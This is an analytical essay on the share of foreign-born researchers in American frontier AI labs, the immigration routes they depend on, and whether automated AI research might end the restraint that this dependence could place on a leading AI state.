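# Foreign-born researchers in American AI labs, and whether automated research would end the need for them

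## Why a leading AI state's need for foreign researchers might restrain it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the leading ones, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are American or owned by American companies, and they recruit worldwide. Many of their researchers are foreign-born, meaning born outside the United States, whatever their citizenship now. Some are still foreign nationals, meaning they are not US citizens and need the government's permission to live and work in the country.

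The United States may at some point hold a large lead in AI over every other country, and its government could use that lead to pressure or dominate them. One argument for expecting restraint is that if American labs cannot keep up their research without people from abroad, Washington has a reason to stay on decent terms with those people and the countries they come from.

The first half of this argument, that a leading AI state needs foreign researchers, is familiar from debates about visas. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, warned that American leadership in AI is at risk if immigration policy repels foreign experts, and that economic and military strength could suffer with it. Kraus's remedy is a better visa system. The second half, that this need might restrain how a government uses its lead, requires a theory of how dependence affects states. Political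 scientists have developed such theories mostly for trade and for migrant labour in farming, construction and domestic work.

Taken apart, the argument makes four claims:

1. The leading state's labs need foreign researchers.
2. The supply of those researchers depends on goodwill, meaning their own willingness to come and stay and their governments' willingness to let them.
3. Wanting that goodwill changes what the leading state's government does.
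4. Automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from writing code to choosing and running experiments) would remove the need.

Claims 1 to 3 must all be true for there to be any restraint. If claim 4 is also true, the restraint would end at about the time the state's lead became most worth using.

Claim 2 is nearly true by definition, since few people take a job in another country against their will. It is informative only if their willingness depends on how the American government behaves, rather than on pay, colleagues and computing power. Claim 3 can be read narrowly, to mean that a government that wants foreign researchers gives them visas and treats them well, or widely, to mean that it also softens its behaviour towards foreign states. A government could easily do the first without the second, so evidence of generous visas would not show that it would use an AI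 lead with restraint.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

A large share of foreign researchers does not by itself show that the labs need them. In *Power and Interdependence*, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish two kinds of dependence, sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm a cut-off does before anyone adjusts, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after the state has adjusted. Vulnerability depends on "the relative availability and costliness of the alternatives", wording that Malit and Tsourapas (2021), in *Weapons of the Weak?*, take from Keohane and Nye.

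Suppose a hospital hires half its nurses from one foreign country, and that country stops letting nurses leave. The hospital is sensitive to the cut-off because its wards run short of nurses within months. It is also vulnerable if no other country trains enough nurses and a local training programme would take a decade, but not if it can fill the posts from elsewhere within a year or two at about the same cost.

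A state is vulnerable because of its dependence on foreign talent if it could not keep up the pace of its AI research without researchers from abroad, even after it had time to train more of its own people or pay them more to switch fields.

To judge from outside whether a host country depends on a migrant group, Malit and Tsourapas propose looking at whether the group dominates a particular sector and whether the country could replace it. Their main cases are Filipino domestic workers in the Gulf. Filipinos made up only 8.49 percent of migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates, but they dominated domestic work, and employers did not want substitutes. A group can therefore be a small part of a workforce and still be very hard to do without. For AI, the immigrant share of the labs' research staff is a better measure than the immigrant share of the American population. It is also useful to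 break down the research staff by sending country, meaning a country whose researchers go to work in the leading state.

The breakdown matters because a state can be heavily dependent on foreigners and hardly dependent on any one foreign government. Tsourapas (2025), in *The Strategic Politics of Cross-Border Mobility*, lists four things that set how exposed a pair of countries is to a break in migration:

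- how much the sending state relies on the money its migrants send home
- how much the host relies on their labour
- how many alternative partners each side has
- how far formal agreements bind the two

Canada reduced its dependence on Caribbean farm workers by opening the same seasonal programme to Mexicans. An American lab that lost access to researchers from one country might likewise hire more from others, if equally able people there want to come. Remittances probably matter little when the migrants are a small group of researchers and the sending countries are as large as India or China.

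Tsourapas's general prediction comes closest in this literature to a theory of claim 3. A materially stronger state has reason to cooperate when it is more exposed than its partner, but it can coerce when it is less exposed, as Russia does with deportation threats against Central Asian states whose citizens work there. His own cases complicate this prediction. He classifies both New Zealand, which hires seasonal workers from Pacific islands, and Malaysia, which hires Indonesians, as the stronger and more exposed party. New Zealand built a stable cooperative scheme, while Malaysia faced repeated Indonesian bans on recruitment and had to renegotiate under pressure. Exposure seems to give a strong state a motive to be accommodating, but the state may not act on that motive until it is forced to.

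### Expected future exchange

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the expectation of continued valuable trade restrains states. He considered the current volume of trade between two great powers a poor guide to whether they will stay at peace. A state that trades heavily but expects to lose access soon has much less to protect by behaving well, and may use force to secure what it expects to lose.

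Copeland gave an example when he answered his reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues. Two states start with economies of 100 units each and no trade. Trade would raise state Y to 110. If the other state later cut off the trade, Y would fall to 85, because it would have reorganised its economy around goods it could no longer get. Copeland measures Y's dependence as the whole drop from 110 to 85, or 25 units. He says liberal theorists count only the 10 units gained from trade, and realists only the 15 lost to adjustment. If the other state gains 7 from trade and would fall to 95 without it, its dependence is 12, so it is less dependent than Y.

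A country that builds its labs around foreign researchers gains from their work, but it may also train fewer of its own citizens than it otherwise would. Losing the foreign researchers later would then leave it worse off than if it had never hired them.

One of the reviewers, Patrick Shea, objected that a state can undo its specialisation after a cut-off and return to 100. Copeland replied that this helps little if its rivals have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 or 130. In a race, then, sensitivity and vulnerability are harder to tell apart. A lab might eventually rebuild its staff, but if that took three years, it could lose its lead in the meantime.

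The theory is awkward for claim 4, because if expectations are what restrain a state, the restraint can weaken once officials believe that AI systems will soon replace foreign researchers, even if the systems can't yet replace anyone. Conversely, a government that doubted the forecasts might keep courting foreign researchers after it no longer needed them. According to City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, Copeland added in a later book that states lean towards softer policies when they expect continued trade to increase their long-term economic power. An American government that expected foreign researchers to matter less every year would not meet that condition.

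Three of the objections to Copeland also apply to AI. First, he assumes that leaders value the future as much as the present, which Shea doubted. The harm from lost goodwill appears slowly, as students who would have become senior researchers go elsewhere, while an official may leave office within four years. Copeland answered that the assumption is a starting point one can relax case by case, and that short-sightedness can explain why some leaders depart from his predictions.

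Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, pointed out that the benefits of trade go mainly to private firms, so there must be some way for those benefits to influence policymakers. Claim 3 also fails to explain how this would happen, which is a serious gap. A shortage of researchers would affect the labs first, and officials would feel it only if the labs could lobby them effectively or if they themselves regarded the labs' progress as a matter of national power.

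Fordham also criticised Copeland's choice of cases. Copeland covered 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991, and so left out long peaceful periods, such as relations between the United States and Britain after 1896. If trade keeps the peace, those are the periods in which its effect would be visible. Restraint in AI policy is hard to study for the same reason, because a government that holds back leaves little to observe.

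### Who holds the goodwill

Two different parties can withhold goodwill, and they have different powers.

A researcher can refuse to come, or can leave. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining in the hope of improvement. The idea that exit restrains governments dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when, as Hirschman recounts, Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed the growth of movable wealth, such as money and bills of exchange, because owners who could take their property abroad were harder to tax or rule arbitrarily. A researcher's skill is movable in much the same way, since it goes wherever the researcher goes.

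The prospect of foreign researchers leaving restrains a government only if they are able to leave and the people in charge mind losing them. Hirschman noted that in modern societies the ability to leave varies with income and wealth. A well-known scientist with offers from three countries can leave much more easily than a recent graduate whose right to stay depends on one employer. Hirschman also observed that when members leave a group after a quarrel, those who remain may feel "good riddance" and change nothing. A government that regards foreign researchers as a security risk, or as competitors for American jobs, could react the same way even if the labs lost staff.

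The sending government also has leverage. Malit and Tsourapas distinguish between restriction, which curbs departures, and repatriation, which calls citizens home. In 2015 Cuba announced that it would again limit the exit of doctors to the United States, as part of negotiations over American immigration policy. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain gave their citizens in Qatar a week or two to return. Malit and Tsourapas expect repatriation to give the sending government more leverage, because losing researchers already in the country does the host more immediate harm than losing new arrivals.

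The Philippines has put pressure on richer countries both by withholding new workers and by helping those already there to leave. In 2014 the Emirates told Filipino diplomats to stop checking domestic workers' contracts, and Manila responded by refusing to process new workers. The dispute lasted until March 2021, when the Emirates agreed, among other things, that workers could keep their passports and have a weekly day of rest. In 2018, after news of the deaths of seven Filipino workers, Manila banned new departures to Kuwait. When Kuwait did not yield, embassy staff began helping workers leave their employers' homes and fly back. Kuwait signed an agreement within three weeks. These cases show that a much poorer country can win concessions from a richer one through its migrants. Two cases are too few to show which method works better, especially since the Kuwaiti one combined both and followed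 a public scandal.

Those concessions concerned the treatment of the migrants, which fits the narrow reading of claim 3. Neither Gulf state changed its wider foreign policy. The workers were also on temporary contracts in countries that offered them no route to citizenship. A researcher who has settled in California, with a permanent right to live there and perhaps children in school, is much harder to call home than those workers were. The home government can offer a well-paid post, appeal to loyalty or put pressure on relatives, but it can rarely force such a person to return, and it has the most control over people who have not yet left.

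So sending governments and individual researchers would respond to different provocations. A government might restrict travel over a trade dispute or a military threat that its scientists abroad cared little about. Researchers might stay away because of visa rules or a hostile mood, whatever their governments thought. Kraus stresses the researchers' decisions, suggesting that small measures add up to a signal about whether foreigners are welcome. Such a signal could reach researchers from many countries at once, so hiring from a wider range of countries would protect the labs less than it would against a single government's ban.

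### The path from student to permanent resident

How easily a foreign researcher can come, stay or leave depends a good deal on American immigration law. Foreign researchers usually enter American labs through an American university. O'Brien (2026) emphasises in *Closing America's Front Door* that at each step they need a specific government approval that their American colleagues do not.

The route begins with a student visa, usually the F-1, though some doctoral students come on the J-1 exchange visa. After graduating, students can work for 12 months while keeping their student status, through Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can apply for 24 more months. OPT has no limit on the number of participants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States*.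 O'Brien writes that more graduates enter the American workforce each year through OPT than through any work visa.

The next step is normally the H-1B, the main work visa for graduates in specialised jobs, which lasts several years and requires an employer as sponsor. This step is the main bottleneck, because the government can award only 85,000 new H-1Bs a year under the cap and employers register several times as many candidates. As Kraus described the system in late 2025, before the changes then under discussion, a random draw decided who could apply, and unsuccessful candidates with an American graduate degree entered a second draw. The cap applies to private labs but not to universities, so a researcher whom a university could hire immediately might have to win a lottery to join a company.

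The last step is the green card, which grants permanent residence. Some graduates get one straight from OPT, but most employers sponsor it while the researcher is on an H-1B or similar visa. Per-country limits on green cards mean Indian and Chinese applicants can wait for years.

The O-1 visa is an alternative route for people who can document extraordinary ability in science, among other fields. It has no annual cap or lottery, which makes it attractive to labs hiring researchers with a strong record of publications or prizes. It is much less suited to a promising 24-year-old with little published work.

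A researcher's immigration status affects how securely the United States can retain them. Someone on OPT or an H-1B adds to the number of researchers in the country, but their right to stay is temporary, and they may have to leave against their will. A permanent resident can change jobs freely and has far less to fear from a change in visa policy. Export-control law, which limits the spread of sensitive technology, makes the same distinction. It treats the release of controlled technology to a "foreign person" inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, but it does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

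### What evidence would bear on each claim

Head counts are the natural starting point for claim 1. Many use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for country of birth, which misclassifies anyone who emigrated as a child or went abroad for that degree. Even a perfect count would measure only how many foreigners the labs employ. Testing whether the labs could manage without them requires cases in which a country lost its foreign scientists or shut them out. The best studies of such cases are natural experiments, which use a sudden outside event, such as a new law, to compare the people or places it affected with those it did not. If they follow research output for long enough, they can separate the initial shock from the damage that remains after adjustment.

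Studies that follow researchers across borders are relevant to claim 2. They can show who comes, who stays and who goes home, but less easily whether a person left because of something the American government did or because of a better offer.

The most direct evidence for claim 3 is what governments have done when keeping foreign talent conflicted with another aim. Recent cases include American decisions on visas and export controls in 2025 and 2026, such as the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Older cases include states that dismissed foreign experts or lost access to them. It is evidence against the claim if a government knowingly accepts the loss of researchers. The absence of hostile action is only weak evidence for the claim, unless a government's papers or officials show that it held back because it feared losing researchers.

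Claim 4 depends partly on what AI systems can do. Tests can measure how well they write research code, run experiments and judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing, a skill called research taste. But test scores cannot show whether a system that does much of a researcher's work would make the remaining human researchers redundant or more valuable. Economists approach that question using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, such as human labour, without reducing output. Enough computing power could replace the missing foreign researchers if the elasticity is high, but if it is low, labs would still need people for whatever the machines could not do.

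## Counts of foreign-born researchers in American AI

No frontier lab publishes the share of its researchers who were born abroad. Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 filing that changes to immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". Two press reports on the filing, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026), give no figure for the company's foreign staff. Outsiders can only count groups that overlap with the labs' staff, such as highly cited researchers, authors of conference papers, company founders and new PhDs. Most of these counts put the foreign share between a half and three quarters, though the definition of "foreign" differs in nearly every one.

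### The most accomplished researchers

In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to identify the leading AI researchers in the United States and find out where they came from. It used AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 by authors at American institutions to list the 100 people with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index. (An h-index of 40 means that a researcher has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) The lists overlapped, leaving 217 names. CSET's analysts then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public records by hand, and classed at least 152 of the 217, or 70 percent, as foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, ten from Britain and nine from Taiwan.

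The employment data date from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Most of the foreign group were over 45, and CSET thought many had probably moved to the United States before 2010. The 70 percent figure is therefore more representative of the generation that built the field than of the people labs have hired since.

CSET's definition is also broad. It covers anyone who was born, went to high school or took any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Cambridge would count. This raises the share, but the analysts also left out everyone whose background they could not establish, which lowers it. The report doesn't include enough information to tell which effect is larger.

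About 74 percent of the 217 researchers were mainly at universities when they published the work in question. The three lists give a rough idea of whether company researchers differ. Of the 100 most-cited people, 61 worked in industry, far more than on the other two lists. Sixty-nine of the most-cited were foreign-born or foreign-educated, compared with 71 of the most-published and 77 of those with the highest h-index. The list with the most company researchers had the lowest foreign share, but the gap is only a few people and the lists overlap.

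### Conference authors

The other much-quoted figures come from NeurIPS, a selective annual AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025, took random samples of accepted papers, looked up every author, and assigned each to the country of their first degree. The 2019 sample had 675 authors and the 2022 sample had 867.

In the 2019 sample, 31 percent of authors at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, 11 percent in Europe and 11 percent in India, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Thus 69 percent did not have an American first degree. For 2022, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the combined share with American or Chinese first degrees at 75 percent, up from 58 percent in 2019, with a reported split of 37 percent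 American and 38 percent Chinese. The Economist (2026) applied the same method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that each group made up roughly 35 percent.

| First degree of authors at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| Anywhere else | 42% | 25% | about 30% |

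The share without an American first degree went from 69 to 63 to about 65 percent, which may not reflect a real change. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole sample and a larger one for subgroups such as authors at US institutions.

The fall in the bottom row, from 42 to 25 percent between 2019 and 2022, is harder to attribute to chance. American institutions seem to have come to rely more on researchers from China without relying more on foreigners overall. An employer that lost access to everyone with a Chinese first degree would have lost about a quarter of this group in 2019 and about a third by 2025. These researchers would be difficult to replace if Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* is right that there are few other sources. It points out that India, the obvious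 alternative, produced 5 percent of the top researchers in the 2022 sample, while China produced 47 percent.

In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived MacroPolo's project with a newer and much larger count than The Economist's. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40 percent of the total. It found that the Chinese share of researchers working in the United States had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022, whereas The Economist's figure of 35 percent would mean a slight fall.

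The difference may come from how they chose their authors. Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, a website where researchers submit papers and describe their own careers. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results. Researchers who fill in a complete history may differ from those who don't. Ma and Yang also start from a different figure for 2022, with 46 percent of authors working in the United States, compared with 42 percent in the older Tracker. The Chinese share can't be stated more precisely than about a third, perhaps somewhat more.

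Ma and Yang's best-known result is that 57 percent of authors earned their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. These figures cover authors worldwide, including those who studied in China and never left, so they do not show who works in American labs.

A website that uses MacroPolo's name gives quite different numbers, which are best avoided. Its *US AI research landscape* gives 72 percent as the share of China-educated researchers who work in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang give 56 percent for 2019, which fits the other totals for that year. Authors with Chinese first degrees made up 29 percent of the sample, and 59 percent of all authors worked at US institutions. If 72 percent of the authors with Chinese first degrees had worked at US institutions, they would have made up about 35 percent of the authors there, instead of the 27 percent in the Tracker. The website's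 *The Global AI Talent Tracker* also has China retaining only 11 percent of its top AI talent, against 37 percent in Sheehan and Zhuang. Its claim that over 65 percent of AI researchers at top US institutions were foreign-born by 2024 may be about right, but it needs a better source.

### Birth, schooling and citizenship

Using the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for country of birth misses some immigrants. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but the Tracker's method would count him as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley. Greg Yang, a founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Hunan province but studied at Harvard (zhangxinyue, 2025), so he would also count as American. Such cases may be getting more common. According to Brookings, Chinese undergraduates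 in the United States have outnumbered Chinese graduate students since 2014.

Conversely, the method counts Americans who take their first degree abroad as foreign. It correctly counts someone from Iran who studies in Canada before moving to California as foreign, but lists their country of origin as Canada.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how far the definition can move the share. Take 100 researchers at US institutions with the 2019 proportions: 31 have an American first degree and 69 have a foreign one. Suppose that eight of the 31 were born abroad, and that three of the 69 were born in the United States. Suppose also that 30 of the foreign-born have become US citizens and another 19 have green cards. Then the number of "foreign" researchers among the same 100 people is:

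- 69 by first degree, as in the Tracker
- 74 by birth (69 − 3 + 8)
- at least 77 by birth or education, as in CSET's count (74 + 3)
- 44 by citizenship (74 − 30)
- 25 under export-control law, which leaves out permanent residents (44 − 19)

The 74 are the right group for measuring how much American AI has gained from immigration, but a new visa rule could affect at most the 44, and the 25 have the least secure position. The foreign-born share can therefore be high even if the government could easily lose only a fairly small number of people. MacroPolo blurs this distinction when it describes 42 percent of the 2022 authors as "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it had collected data on their degrees and employers but not their citizenship.

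Counts of new PhDs do use citizenship. In the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), the Council of Economic Advisers found that nearly half of the PhD graduates in fields relevant to AI were not US citizens. For science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole, IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) says that more than half of the PhD graduates from 2015 to 2017 were foreign nationals, while CSET cites a figure of 44 percent international students for 2017. The two figures could differ because foreign nationals include permanent residents, who don't need a student visa, or because the two sources include different fields. Either way, roughly half of the new PhDs a lab might want to hire need the government's permission to take the job.

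### Founders

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that argues for more skilled immigration. Its *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) looked at the "AI 50", Forbes magazine's annual list of promising start-ups. Of the 42 American companies on the 2025 list, 25 (60 percent) had at least one immigrant founder. They include OpenAI, whose co-founders Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba were born in South Africa, the Soviet Union and Poland, and Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark was born in Britain. An earlier CSET study found 66 percent for the 2019 list.

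These percentages are shares of companies, and the share of founders who are immigrants must be much lower. If every company had three founders drawn at random from a pool that was 26 percent immigrants, the chance that all three were American-born would be 0.74³, or about 40 percent, so about 60 percent of companies would have at least one immigrant founder. IFP's result could arise even if about three quarters of the founders were born in the United States.

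The founders also come from a different mix of countries than the researchers. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) lists nine from India, eight from China and three from France. In CSET's count of leading researchers, people from China outnumbered those from India by more than three to one. Founder counts are weak evidence about research staff. A company needs its founders most at the start, and most of the founders in these counts have already settled in the United States.

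### What is known about the labs' own staff

When Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named eleven researchers who were joining it. All eleven were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a company memo described by Metz and Tan (*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). According to a leaked list mentioned by The Economist, half of the lab's researchers were from China.

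Eleven people is a tiny sample, but the result is still a little surprising. If 70 percent of the researchers Meta might have hired were immigrants, a random group of eleven would be all immigrants only about one time in fifty. The most sought-after researchers may be more likely than the rest to be foreign-born. But Meta did not pick at random. Researchers recommend people they have worked or studied with, and a few such links could easily produce this group.

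The closest thing to a head count at a frontier lab is The Economist's analysis of 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5, its main model of 2025. It found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This is less than half the Chinese share among conference authors at US institutions, but the 483 include people in marketing, design and management. If only half were researchers, and that half included everyone with a Chinese degree, the share among researchers would be 30 percent, not far from the conference figure. The analysis gives no figures for people from India, Europe or anywhere else.

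Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though one could be done, at least where a company names the researchers behind its work. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 researchers named on the main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China.

Visa records name individual companies. Metz and Tan report that Meta received around 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025, more than any company except Amazon. Rahman reports that 219 people were approved for H-1Bs at Anthropic over the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. The difference mostly reflects the companies' sizes. Neither number can be turned into a share of researchers, because H-1Bs cover every kind of graduate job, and at a company as large as Meta most of them probably go to people who do no AI research. The counts also exclude researchers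 on OPT or an O-1, and those who already have a green card or citizenship.

In a 2023 letter to the government, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic wrote that it had filled some posts through the H-1B visa and that hiring AI experts was hard because of a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers". The company was asking for easier visas, so it had a reason to claim a shortage, but the claim may still be true.

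### From conference authors to lab staff

Direct counts are scarce, so most claims about the labs rest on samples of NeurIPS authors. These samples provide a good deal of information about the pool from which the labs hire. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked at US institutions. Of those still in the country six years later, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Many had moved there from universities.

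These counts are a worse guide to the exact makeup of a lab, and they may overstate the foreign share. IFP argues that some foreign researchers who would rather work in industry stay in academia because universities are exempt from the H-1B cap. The samples also include graduate students, many of whom will never join a lab, and leave out engineers who don't publish.

The Economist adds that Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to present at the conference, since they often need such papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. The promotion incentive applies mostly to academics in China, so it should distort the worldwide figures more than those for authors at US institutions. The labs' secrecy is a more serious problem, because the sample leaves out many of the people it would be most useful to count.

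Meta's eleven hires are weak evidence of an error in the other direction, at least among the most sought-after people. Overall, most researchers at the American frontier labs are probably foreign-born. The counts are consistent with any share between a half and three quarters, and with a somewhat lower share at a particular lab. The share who are still foreign nationals is certainly lower, but there is no good estimate of it.

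## Studies that follow researchers across borders

A head count measures a stock, the number of researchers in a country at a given moment. A flow is the number who arrive or leave over a period. The stock can stay high for years after arrivals drop sharply. Suppose a country has 10,000 foreign researchers, and each year 1,500 arrive and 300 leave. If arrivals fall by 80 percent, to 300, and departures don't change, the total will stop growing by 1,200 a year but remain at 10,000.

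Goodwill toward the United States probably affects arrivals more than departures. A settled researcher who dislikes American policy has to uproot a household to leave, while a student in Beijing or Bangalore can just apply elsewhere. If American behaviour is putting researchers off, the effect should appear first among people who have not yet come.

### Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019

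Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 conference sample. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

With only 100 people in the group, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. If the measured share is right, the group lost a little over 2 percent of its members a year. At that rate, 79 of the 100 would still be there after ten years.

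CSET found a similar figure for new PhDs in older data, which run to 2018. Nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. The most recent graduates the data could follow for that long finished around 2013, well before the worst of the tension between the United States and China.

The 2019 group is also a favourable sample for the United States, because all of its members had already come and published at a leading conference, and some had probably been in the country for many years. Forty of the 87 who stayed are now professors at American universities. New graduates have less to give up by leaving. A doctoral student at the University of Texas, quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, guessed that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay and 30 percent go back to China. This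 is only one student's impression, but there seems to be no newer stay rate for AI PhDs to compare it with.

Of the ten who returned to China, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at some of China's top universities. They matter more than their number suggests, because a country that keeps 87 percent of its researchers can still lose several of those best able to build a rival industry.

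### The fall in the AI Index

A much gloomier figure comes from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the annual statistical report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their public work, such as papers, data deposits and new models. These "authors and inventors" are a far larger group than the conference authors. Zeki counted 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025.

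The chapter's mobility chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a 12-month rolling average. The American figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Every value printed for 2025 is a multiple of one twelfth, which is consistent with an average of 12 monthly counts. If the figures are such averages, the United States had a net gain of about 3,900 people in the peak year and 312 in 2025.

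Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive or because more people leave. A gain of 312 might be 400 arrivals and 88 departures, or 5,000 arrivals and 4,688 departures. The chart shows only the net figure, so it doesn't establish that arrivals fell by 80 percent.

The series also seems to leave out China. Stanford HAI describes Zeki's data as covering talent outside China, and China is not among the 21 countries in the chart. In 2025, net gains across those countries totaled 502 people and net losses totaled 498. Such a close match would be unlikely if the data included many people from other countries. The series therefore probably covers only moves among these 21 countries, which would exclude China, the largest single source of foreign researchers in American AI. India, which had the largest net loss of any country in the chart, may account for much of the American decline. Stanford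 HAI describes India's outflow, once very large, as rebounding near the end of the period.

Recent moves may also be undercounted. If Zeki finds people through their output, it may not record a move until the person publishes or releases something at the new place, which can take a year or more. The chapter's discussion of mobility does not mention any allowance for this delay. Missing moves in both directions would shrink every country's net flow towards zero in the latest year, and the figures for the United States and India both shrank. The fall since 2022 is too steep for a lag to explain fully unless the lag is very long, but the 80 percent drop in a single year is the part of the series most likely to change as later data come in.

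Even the peak net gain of 3,900 was less than 2 percent of the 220,520 people already in the country, so if migration stopped altogether, the effect would hardly show in a head count for several years.

### Thirty to one

In October 2026 the New York Times ran a story on China's difficulty in recruiting foreign scientists, which The Straits Times reprinted as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). According to its summary, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) restates this as one researcher who "made the reverse move", which sounds like a count of moves in a year.

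Ma and Yang's study for the Carnegie Endowment found that for every conference author with an American first degree who worked in China in 2022, 46 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States.

Return migration barely shows up in this ratio. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China. In Ma and Yang's terms, he is a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, the same as someone who never left. If a thousand people like him returned next year, the American side would fall by a thousand, but the Chinese side would not rise. But a Chinese citizen who earned a first degree at Berkeley and went back to Shanghai would count as an American who had moved to China.

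The study's figure for the American "net gain", 2,145 researchers, is easy to misread in the same way. In a sample of just over 10,000 authors, 34 percent worked in the United States and 13 percent had taken their first degree there. The difference, 21 percent of the sample, is about 2,100 people. The net gain is therefore the result of decades of migration, and perhaps very little of it happened in 2025.

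Ma and Yang found that, among authors with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang give 37 percent for 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a separate count of the 2025 conference, which also found that nearly 70 percent had remained in China and that about three fifths had continued their studies there.

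It may seem strange that more Chinese researchers stay at home while their share of the American workforce has also risen. The explanation is partly arithmetic:

| Out of every 100 conference authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a Chinese first degree | 46 | 57 |
| Had a Chinese first degree and worked in China | 26 | 39 |
| Had a Chinese first degree and worked elsewhere | 20 | 18 |
| Worked in the United States, from any country | 46 | 34 |

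The share of authors who were Chinese researchers working abroad fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%, but the share at American institutions fell much faster. Chinese researchers could therefore become a larger part of the American group without more of them choosing America. The conference has grown, so the number abroad may still have risen. These figures are consistent with the United States depending more on China for researchers than before, while attracting a smaller share of those China produces.

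### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Chinese researchers who stay at home can now do work that once required moving to America. The best evidence is DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model shook financial markets in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers, using the institutions listed on their publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

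Of the 201 authors whose affiliations could be found, 111, or 55 percent, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of the nine were still affiliated with an American institution.

The Hoover Institution update of June 2026 added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. The pattern hardly changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Time spent in the United States did not predict who went back.

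Some of the individual careers in the 2025 study look wrong. It lists a few DeepSeek authors as currently holding posts at places such as Boston Children's Hospital. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his companies in China. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, and OpenAlex may have merged several people's records. Such mistakes would mostly give foreign careers to people who never left China, so the true home-grown share could be higher than 55 percent. But someone who took a foreign master's degree without publishing anything while abroad would look entirely home-trained.

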